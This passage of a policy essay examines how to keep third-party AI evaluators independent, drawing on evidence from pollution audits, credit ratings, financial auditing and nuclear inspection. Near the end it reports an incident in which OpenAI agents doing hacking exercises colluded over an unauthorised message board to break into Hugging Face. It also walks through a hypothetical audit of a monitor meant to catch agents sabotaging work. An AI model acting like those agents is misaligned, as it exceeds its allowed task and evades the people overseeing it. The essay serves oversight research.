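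The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. They were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where somebody was ready to act on them. An AI developer may likewise have little reason to fix a problem that an honest evaluator reports if no regulator or customer will respond.

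### What the package cannot show about its parts

The 80% fall in false reports was the effect of several changes made together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Factories got all of the first three changes or none of them, and the fee was nearly twice what auditors earned under the old system. The researchers couldn't test the changes separately because 473 factories were too few.

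Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the comparison is over time, not between randomly assigned groups, so another change that season could have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a surprise back-check there. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

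The higher fee probably did little by itself. The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit on average, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. Firms that worked under both systems also reported differently in each, even though they had the extra income in both cases.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or take a bribe from the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor will still skip laboratory tests if the fee doesn't cover them. An AI scheme that adopted only central payment, or only random assignment, could not be expected to reproduce the Gujarat result.

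Even the full package would be harder to run in AI. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test, but the developer may have updated the model by then, and the two evaluators may disagree about what counts as success. The Gujarat researchers also drew the lots and raised the money for the fees themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a regulator would run the scheme as honestly. It was also too short to show whether back-checkers would start colluding with auditors, a possibility the researchers raise.

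### When the payer changes and when the client can go next door

Two studies of other industries help separate the effects of the changes combined in the Gujarat package. One, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), compares ratings of the same bonds by two credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970.

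While investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had been correcting a general tendency to rate too strictly, its other ratings would have risen too.

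The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that issuers should keep paying for their credit ratings. It concludes that this arrangement gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings. Its evidence includes the 2008 crisis, when mortgage investments with better ratings defaulted less often than those with worse ones. This suggests that the agencies ranked the investments in roughly the right order, but the ratings could still all have been too high. In *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (2015), Dyess reports that agencies gave their top grade to most of the mortgage securities they rated before the crisis, and later downgraded 90% of those from 2006–2007 to below investment grade.

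Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations often limit how much risk an investor may hold, so a generous rating lets the investor buy a riskier and more profitable bond. Similarly, if companies that want to use an AI model paid for its evaluation, some would want accurate warnings, but others might prefer a report that justified a decision they had already made.

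The other study, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), concerns choice. It examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, but drivers could choose the facility. Most facilities also repaired cars, which was worth far more to them than the tests. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

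Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, model and neighbourhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more rival meant that about 1% of the cars that should have failed passed instead. Pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. New facilities were especially lenient when they had rivals nearby.

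The researchers didn't assign rivals at random, but the comparison with those closed facilities makes it unlikely that something else about crowded neighbourhoods explains the result. The effect of each rival is small, but it arose even with a fixed price and a state agency that carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. For AI, this suggests that fixing evaluators' fees would not stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and that more choice of evaluators could make the problem worse.

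### Five arrangements for AI

The main options for AI differ in who holds each of these powers.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | It shops for a lenient evaluator or puts pressure on the one it has |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | The fund's managers | Large contributors threaten to leave |
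| Assignment | A regulator, a board or a lottery | The developer, through a fixed fee or levy | The regulator or board | Poor matches, or capture of whoever assigns |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, and the evaluator chooses its projects | Donors | Donors | Money runs short, or donors have interests of their own |
| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The government | Politics, tight budgets or a lack of skilled staff |

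A developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, no matter who selects and pays the evaluator. Each of the last four arrangements therefore also needs a legal right of access or a binding promise of access from the developer.

When developers pay their evaluators, Brundage and colleagues want the evaluators to refuse contingent fees and avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an evaluator with five equally large clients would get 20% from each. So few companies build frontier models that a specialist could hardly meet the usual limit without taking on other kinds of work.

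Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't depend on client fees, but their future income is still uncertain. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small to support large-scale evaluation. It does let evaluators work on questions that no client would pay to have answered, so it is more useful for developing new tests than for routine audits of every major model.

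A public evaluator doesn't risk losing a client when it reports problems. UK AISI, the largest, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals that would go further, including a single independent testing body and a government agency that approves AI systems before release. But public inspection can also fail. The Gujarat court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution standards.

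Brundage and colleagues also mention business customers and insurers as possible payers. They don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence. But in January 2026 they urged the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of the year, before evaluation grew much larger.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Leading companies would pay into it, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal assumes this spending is $19–100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10–50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

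An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum could start it by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Evaluators would have to show a record in red-teaming and good internal security. They would move to a different developer after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The fund would also need a way to punish companies that retaliate.

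The fund would break the direct commercial link between a developer and its evaluator, but voluntary contributions would make the fund less independent. If four developers paid in $50m, $40m, $20m and $10m, the largest contributor could remove 42% of the budget by leaving, and the managers would know this when they chose its evaluator. This threat would be vaguer than a client's threat to change auditors, and it would put pressure on the managers rather than the evaluator, but it could still make the managers cautious. A compulsory levy would remove most of the threat. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing.

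A common fund that pays flat fees also gives evaluators no financial reason to search hard. Koivula and Tlaie call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work. This would help, especially if that person repeated some of the tests instead of only reading the report. In Gujarat, a different organisation repeated some of the tests, and in the second year the results affected the auditor's pay.

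### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to adopting an assignment system for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The amendment would have created a board to choose which agencies rated structured securities, the complex investments whose ratings had failed badly. The board would also have tracked how well each agency's ratings held up, according to Fortune's *No Franken scare for Moody's* (2010).

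The plan, as described in International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*, called for a board with at least four investors, one issuer representative, one rating agency representative and one independent member. Agencies would have applied to qualify for particular types of security, and the board would have assigned a qualified agency to each new deal by a partly random method. Issuers could still have hired other agencies for additional ratings.

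Under that last provision, the issuer in the earlier example of ratings shopping could still have published the highest of three estimates, about 108 for an asset worth 100. But investors would also have seen a rating that the issuer had not chosen, which would have averaged 100.

The plan never took effect. Dyess writes that the amendment passed by a wide majority, but that Congress took it out of the bill because the rating industry protested. The final act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC then had to create an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better.

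In December 2012 the SEC sent Congress a report that compared assignment with two alternatives and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports that the staff wanted more research before any decision. The roundtable took place in May 2013. Two months later, a speech in the Congressional Record (2013) noted that ratings shopping "continues to this day". The instruction to set up an assignment system is still in the U.S. Code, but the SEC has never set one up.

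Nobody tried the plan, so its failure is evidence about politics, not about whether assignment works. By 2010 the rating agencies were rich and well organised, and had a lot to lose. AI evaluators are still few and small, and many depend on donations, so changing who selects and pays them would probably meet less resistance from the evaluators now than in ten years. Developers may resist the change whenever it is made.

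### Objections to assignment

Assigning auditors by lottery requires a pool of competent evaluators, and there are few in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only one organisation can test for a certain danger, a lottery can only select that organisation.

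It is still possible to pay that organisation from a pool and to stop the developer from dismissing it. Better terms may also attract new evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system in both years than it had room for. Demos' *Rating Agencies and Franken Amendment Key Questions and Answers* similarly argued that the Franken plan would open the field to smaller agencies. When issuers choose, the field can stay closed for a long time. Three agencies still earned 91% of the industry's revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). A larger field also gives developers more opportunity to shop for a lenient evaluator if they can choose, but not if evaluators are assigned by lottery.

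These replies work better for the future than for the present, because assigning evaluators to every frontier model at once would overload the few that exist. A regulator could start by assigning them in areas where several organisations have the skills, such as testing safeguards against misuse.

Evaluators also specialise, Apollo in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so a simple lottery could assign either one to work outside its specialty. The lottery should draw only from evaluators that have qualified for the task, as the Franken board would have done for each type of security. A lead auditor chosen by lot could also hire specialists.

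Matching is harder when a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of initial learning. When the developer pays the evaluator, long relationships are risky partly because the developer can threaten to end them. If only the regulator can end the assignment, the evaluator can spend time learning the systems without giving the developer that power. The evaluator would still become familiar with the developer over several years, so the assignment should end at some point.

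AI developers worry about leaks more than the owners of a textile factory would. An evaluator with deep access may see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and may work for a competitor next month. Developers now choose evaluators they trust with this information. If evaluators were instead assigned from a list, good security would have to be a condition of joining it. Brundage and colleagues describe other protections, including working on the developer's premises, using monitored devices and having different teams handle different secrets.

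Technology may eventually reduce the need for developers and evaluators to trust each other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that lets both sides protect their information during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in use. For now, giving evaluators deep access mostly means letting them see secrets. The risk of leaks justifies letting developers object to a particular evaluator on security grounds, but not letting them choose the replacement. Whoever handles the objections should publish how often each developer makes them.

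A board that assigns evaluators can become a target for influence. A developer that can't influence its evaluator may lobby the board instead, and a government may use the board to punish or protect a company. Dyess accepts that the Franken board would have created new conflicts of interest, but considers them preferable to the conflict between a rating agency and the issuer that hires it. Giving investors most of the board's seats was meant as a safeguard, but Fazeli's results on Egan-Jones suggest it would have been an imperfect one, because investors sometimes benefit from inflated ratings too.

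A public lottery is a better defence, since a captured board can't steer a draw that everyone can check. The board could still admit weak evaluators to the list, exclude tough ones or set fees too low for serious work, but those decisions are fewer than the assignments and easier for outsiders to watch. The securitisation industry also complained that a government board would replace the rating agencies' independent judgement. CEPR (2013), an economic think tank, replied that the government already decided which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes. A state that licensed AI auditors and then let developers choose among them would likewise be deciding whose audits counted.

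### The case for letting developers choose

Some of the most influential proposals for AI auditing would have developers pay their own auditors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and require developers to pay them for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a related model, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into draft legislation. In these plans, the state sets the safety outcomes it wants, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to certify that developers meet them. Under the current bills, the developer would typically choose and pay its IVO.

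AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the supporters' reasons before arguing against that part of the design. Legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and fixed rules soon fall behind the technology. Private verifiers are closer to the work, and if they have to compete for business, they have a reason to improve and update their methods.

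Developers' expertise is a persuasive reason to let them choose their evaluators. A developer usually knows which evaluator can handle its systems, and a developer that wants to find its own problems may choose better than any board. The argument that competition will improve evaluation is weaker, because evaluators will compete on whatever developers reward. Developers may reward technical skill and speed, but many will also reward leniency. The threat of losing a state licence, which supporters can cite as a safeguard, may not prevent independent verification organisations (IVOs) from being too lenient. New York withdrew licences from vehicle emissions testers, yet testers with more competitors still passed more cars.

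Verifiers can still compete when a separate body assigns their work. Demos expected rating agencies under the Franken plan to compete on diligence and accuracy instead of on generous ratings. An assigning body could give more work to AI evaluators whose results held up under back-checks, much as Gujarat paid its more accurate auditors more. This would be easier for tests that another team can repeat than for judgements about whether a company's overall approach to safety is adequate.

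Developers could also choose one evaluator and accept a second, assigned one, as issuers would have done under the Franken plan. A workforce of a few hundred couldn't do every assessment twice, but the assigned evaluator could repeat a random sample. If developers commissioned 50 outside assessments a year, repeating a fifth of them, the rate in Gujarat, would take 10 assignments. The developer would still get an evaluator that knew its systems, and that evaluator would know that someone the developer hadn't chosen might check its work.

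## Keeping auditors apart from the engineers they assess

Having a regulator or a lottery assign evaluators can stop a developer from picking a friendly one. But the assigned evaluator may still own shares in the developer, have worked there recently, or hope to work there later. Such ties are common because the field is small. Other professions have rules against each kind of tie.

| Tie | How it could affect the audit | Rule meant to cut it |
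|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | A bad report lowers the auditor's own wealth | Ban on holdings, or disclosure |
| A past job there | The auditor judges former colleagues, and perhaps their own work | Cooling-off period before auditing |
| A hoped-for job there | The auditor avoids offending a future employer | Cooling-off period before joining the developer |
| Friendship with the engineers | The auditor gives them the benefit of the doubt | Rotation of lead staff or of the whole firm |
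| Advice on a safeguard, or a joint paper about it | The auditor judges their own ideas | Ban on consulting for the same client, or separate teams |
| Engineers who set the scope and receive the report | They can narrow the audit or soften its wording | Reporting line to the board |

Each rule also excludes some people or knowledge from the audit. A large profession can absorb that loss more easily than AI evaluation can, so it matters how much good each rule does.

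### Shares in the developer

Many of the people best able to audit a frontier developer hold shares in one, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a rule that depends on a person's role in the audit. Lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit and should disclose any indirect interest. Everyone else on the audit may keep their shares but should disclose them.

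An indirect interest is typically a stake in a fund that owns the developer's shares among many others. If a critical report lowered the developer's value by 2%, an auditor with $3m in its shares would lose $60,000. An auditor with $200,000 in a pension fund that has 5% of its money in the developer would lose $200, which is unlikely to influence anyone.

One gap in the proposal is that a specialist who isn't the lead can run the test on which the whole audit depends while owning a large shareholding. Brundage and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a subcontractor does the real work and the lead auditor is in charge in name only. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. But a signature helps only if the lead can judge the specialist's work. It would be safer to extend the ban to anyone who decides whether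 a result counts as a problem or how serious it is.

The other gap is that the ban covers only shares in the company under audit. An auditor who still holds a large stake in a former employer may gain from a harsh report on its competitor. Disclosure should therefore cover shares in any frontier developer. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice, so some who are willing to sell will still have to stay out of lead roles for a while.

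### Past jobs and hoped-for jobs

Cooling-off periods can apply before or after an audit. In the United States, a bank's senior examiner may not take a job at that bank for a year after leaving the supervisory agency. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both before and after AI audits. Where a long period would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees work on its audit as subcontractors with a very specific technical task, but not lead it. The auditor would have to justify and prominently disclose any such exception.

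Making engineers wait before they audit a former employer gives their loyalties time to fade, but in AI their knowledge probably fades faster. An engineer who left two years ago may know little about how the company trains its models now and still have the same friends there.

A short gap may not end the relationship between an auditor and a client. In China, the partner in charge of a company's audit has to hand over the client after a fixed term but can return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that clients were more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had made large corrections to their accounts just before the two years were up. The returning partners also tended to treat those clients more favourably. If both sides expect the partner to return, the partner still has future work to lose during the gap.

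An evaluator's hope of being hired by the company is harder to regulate, and it doesn't always lead to leniency. Someone who wants an offer may avoid annoying a future boss, but may also try to impress the company by finding a flaw that nobody else could. The effect probably depends on who does the hiring, since a head of safety research might admire a clever attack more than a product manager with a launch date to meet would.

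Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer weakens both motives. It also makes evaluation a less attractive career, since developers can usually pay much more and some people take evaluation jobs partly to get hired by one later. A lighter rule would have evaluators leave an audit as soon as they start discussing a job with the developer. This would address actual offers but not the hope of getting one.

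### Advice on safeguards, and joint papers

Financial auditors face strict limits on consulting for companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues want the same limits in AI. The line between auditing and consulting is harder to draw in AI because a useful finding usually contains some advice. For example, if an evaluator reports that a monitor misses commands hidden inside a script, the engineers know what to fix.

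A workable boundary would let the evaluator explain why a safeguard failed and test the repaired version, but not choose or build the repair. Once an evaluator has recommended a particular design or written code for the repair, someone else should test it.

Joint papers need similar treatment, even when neither side pays the other. An evaluator who has published a safety method with a developer's staff would be embarrassed if the method failed. Apollo and OpenAI, for example, published joint research on training against scheming. Little would be lost if the co-authors sat out the part of an audit that concerns their method, but excluding them from the whole audit would remove some of the people who know most about scheming.

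An evaluator can also have separate teams, one to advise developers and one to audit them. This stops individuals from auditing their own work, but both teams still have the same managers and depend on the same income. While evaluators are scarce, this arrangement may be an acceptable compromise for low-stakes audits if the report discloses that another of the evaluator's teams advised the developer. It would be a poor safeguard for an organisation that earns more from advice than from audits, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

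### Auditors who return to the same client

Some of the best evidence on auditors' familiarity with those they audit comes from factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The company's staff checked working conditions, including child labour, working hours, wages and safety, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

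The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. They also accounted for the fact that violations tend to fall from one audit to the next. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead rather than at random, but the researchers found no sign that this distorted the results. They had no independent count of the real violations, so they couldn't tell whether a returning auditor had overlooked a problem, excused it or known from the last visit that it wasn't one.

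Other differences between audits mattered at least as much. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. Each extra training course taken by the team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, up to an estimated peak at about nine years of service. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

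The 4% is a net figure that already includes whatever the returning auditors gained from knowing the factory. It suggests that familiarity is a real problem in AI evaluation but not the most urgent one, and that training evaluators may achieve more than keeping them away from companies they have already visited. An AI evaluator may also gain more from a second visit than a factory auditor does, because learning a developer's internal systems may take weeks, while an auditor can find the fire exits in an afternoon.

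### Replacing the lead auditor or the whole firm

Accounting has rotation rules for individual partners and, in some places, for whole audit firms. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit has to step down after five years and stay away for another five. The European Union allows partners seven years, followed by three years away, and also makes companies change audit firms. The limit for a firm is normally ten years, though member states can extend it to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit the company jointly.

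The largest American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found little benefit from changing partners. It used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 clients of six big audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. Audit quality did not decline as partners approached their five-year limit, and it hardly improved when a new partner took over. The main exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change. New partners worked longer hours at first, and fees fell.

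The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects. But every partner was subject to the five-year limit, so the study can't show what would have happened after ten or fifteen years with the same client. Gipper and colleagues think five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that American lawsuits and inspections keep auditors careful anyway. AI evaluators face far weaker outside checks than these auditors do.

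Results from other countries conflict. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found better audits in China in the years immediately around a compulsory change of partner (*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*). Supporters of rotation attribute such gains partly to peer review, because a partner who knows a successor will soon read the files has a reason to tidy them up. That works only if the successor is willing to expose mistakes. CUHK Business School points out that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China raise doubts about the practice. In AI evaluation, the successor will often be a former colleague of the person they replace.

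Changing the audit firm affects what auditors look at more than changing only the partner does. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, studied the "key audit matters" in European audit reports, which are the issues the auditor considered most significant that year, for 1,542 companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. On average, 21% of these issues were new in a given year. A new audit firm raised that share by 18 percentage points, and a new partner at the same firm by only 3. New topics are evidence of a fresh look, but they don't show that the new firm found more errors. The old firm may have dropped a topic because it had dealt with it.

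New audit firms also make mistakes while they learn. Italy has required listed companies to rotate auditors since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that new firms there worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year while charging 16% less, though their later fees more than made up for the discount. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later, and the paper concludes that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation.

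Another study of Italian audits suggests a different benefit. Audit firms served three-year terms, and Bocconi University reports that they were most cautious about a client's accounts in the third and last term, when the client could not reappoint them. In the flat-fee model, V is close to zero in that term because the auditor has no future work to lose. The firm also knows the client best by then, which could also explain its caution. If the threat of losing the client does matter, a single fixed term would remove it from the start, provided the client couldn't end the term early.

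For AI, these studies support changing the lead auditor every few years more strongly than changing the organisation. Perhaps only one or two organisations can test for a particular danger, and replacing one means losing its knowledge of the developer's systems. An assigned evaluator could instead serve one long fixed term, change its lead auditor halfway through and have another organisation repeat part of its work. The new lead would need to work alongside the old one for some time. American audit firms already arrange this overlap for large clients, though it probably also passes on some of the old partner's assumptions.

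### Working closely with engineers

The main objection to all these rules is that distance makes problems harder to find. Engineers know which logs are misleading, which safeguards they added in a hurry, and which tests the model has already seen. Apollo could not reach a conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's alignment because it had only three days with the model, while METR staff who spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal monitoring found new vulnerabilities.

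Suppose an evaluator working at a distance finds half of a developer's serious problems and reports 90% of those, so the public hears about 45% of the total. If working alongside the engineers raised the share it finds to 70%, the public would hear about more problems as long as the evaluator still reported more than about 64% of what it found. Working closely with engineers can therefore benefit the public even if the evaluator loses considerable independence, and it makes sense to look for arrangements that keep that loss small.

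Nuclear inspection is a long-running attempt to do that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations "resident inspectors" at power plants, where they see the same managers and control-room staff every day. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of its inspection manual from March 2025, sets out how the agency tries to keep them objective:

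- Inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.
- Their managers talk to them several times a week and, where practicable, watch them at work at least once a year.
- During these visits, managers check among other things whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant says.
- The yearly performance review records how objective the inspector has been. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant.

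The manual doesn't limit an inspector's total time in the job or number of postings. NRC guidance (2026) provides for about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming residents, so the agency evidently values local knowledge. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, but it kept at least two residents at every operating plant.

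One weakness in the agency's methods is that senior managers ask the plants for feedback about NRC activities, which gives a plant a chance to complain about a tough inspector. Under the manual, managers are supposed to check whether a complaint is valid before they act on it. The manual describes only what the NRC requires, and a rule such as the week at another site may be useful even if nobody has measured its effect.

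Banking shows that an examiner's own agency can be too close to the firms it supervises. Supervisors have long stationed staff inside the largest American banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, said it fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. If her account is right, her managers were too close to the bank even though she had kept her distance.

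Boeing's arrangement went further than either of these, because its own employees did much of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' staff check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules, because it lacks the people to do all the checks itself and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees under FAA oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

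The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information about the aircraft. They were close enough to discover the problems, but in some cases they raised concerns only inside Boeing and not with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who fills these positions and prohibiting interference with the work of the people in them.

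The crashes had several causes, including Boeing's design decisions and the FAA's poor understanding of the software, so we can't tell from them how much delegation mattered. The comparison with nuclear plants is still useful because resident inspectors and Boeing's representatives both work next to the engineers, but the NRC decides the inspectors' pay and promotion, while Boeing decided its representatives'. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer is in a safer position if someone else employs them, reviews their work and can protect their job.

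Apollo's planned staff inside OpenAI would be closer to nuclear inspectors in one respect, because they would work for Apollo rather than the company they assess. But OpenAI can end the arrangement, while a power plant can't dismiss the NRC, so OpenAI could still put pressure on the staff through Apollo. An evaluator can resist that pressure more easily if it could survive losing the relationship. Buck Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence.

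Until a regulator oversees AI audits, it is usually best for auditors to answer to the developer's board instead of its engineers. Since 2002, American law has made a committee of independent directors, not the finance department, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. An AI developer's board could do the same. Brundage and colleagues also want boards and executives to receive full audit reports, even when the public sees a shortened version. Board oversight would protect auditors from the engineers whose work they criticise, but not from the company as a whole, since directors may own shares and want the model released.

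### An audit team that takes help from engineers

A hypothetical audit shows how a team could use the engineers' knowledge without letting them decide the result. A developer claims that its monitoring system catches at least 90% of attempts by AI agents to sabotage work inside the company. The lead auditor owns no shares in AI developers, has never worked for this one and reports to a committee of its board. Two evaluators run the tests. A specialist who left the developer eight months ago, and still owns its shares, connects the team's tools to the monitor. To keep producing facts separate from analysing them, an analyst who runs no tests judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

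1. Before testing starts, the lead auditor writes down what counts as catching an attempt and sends the definition to the board committee. The engineers may correct factual errors in it but can't change the standard.
2. An engineer explains how the monitor works and where it keeps its records. The two evaluators choose the attacks and don't tell the engineer or the specialist what they are.
3. The evaluators make 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches 850 of them, or 85%.
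4. The engineer replies that 75 of the 150 misses came from a fault in the test environment, and that the monitor would have caught them in normal use. If the lead auditor accepted this, the score would be 92.5% and the developer's claim would stand.
5. The lead auditor asks for the explanation in writing, and the evaluators repeat all 1,000 attempts in a copy of the system that the company really uses. The monitor now catches 40 of the 75 disputed attempts, but misses 25 that it caught the first time. The score is 86.5%.
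6. The analyst concludes that the claim is wrong. The lead auditor signs the report, which includes the engineer's objection and the results of both runs, and sends it to the committee and the engineers at the same time.

The engineer was partly right, and without their help the team would have blamed the monitor for 40 misses it doesn't make in normal use. Repeating only the disputed attempts would have given 89%, which is too high, because engineers have much more reason to question misses than successes. The specialist saved the team time but had no say in which attacks the team tried or how it scored them.

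The auditors still have to trust that the copy matches the real system. The developer could also have refused to supply a copy, or ended the audit after the first run. Keeping the auditors' judgement separate from the engineers' would not have helped then, unless the contract gave the auditors a right to the second run.

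## Contract terms on access, confidentiality and publication

Even an evaluator with no shares in a developer and no personal ties to its staff works under a contract with the developer that sets what the evaluator may examine, how long it has and who decides what is published. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information under one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

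In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing hacking exercises worked together for days to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. Their investigation is unusually well documented and shows several points at which a developer can weaken a finding, intentionally or not.

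### Scope

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many key events fell in that week, when about 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorised, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). OpenAI's own report ran from before the attack to the days after it, but readers had no outside check on what it said about events before 7 July or after 13 July.

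The investigators also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, where one commenter complained that they had a fixed list of seven questions. The list left out how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a broader pattern.

A narrow scope can have innocent reasons. It probably helped the investigators publish within about six weeks of the events, and covering just one week of activity took 91 pages. But a narrow scope can also hide a problem, because a report can be accurate and unaltered yet leave out the worst evidence if it falls outside the agreed dates.

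A contract can protect an evaluation by giving the evaluator the right to follow the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A contract could reserve a fifth of the evaluator's working days for relevant leads that neither side foresaw. If the developer blocked a lead, it would have to give written reasons that the evaluator could publish. These leads would take up staff time that the developer can't plan for, and it might have to open files on projects unrelated to the original question.

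Readers also need to know who set the scope. OpenAI's 2026 playbook for outside evaluations usefully recommends that reports state which claim the evaluators tested, on which system, with what budget, and how they checked for distortions such as reward hacking. But it doesn't recommend that reports state who chose the scope or who had to approve the text.

### Late or shallow access

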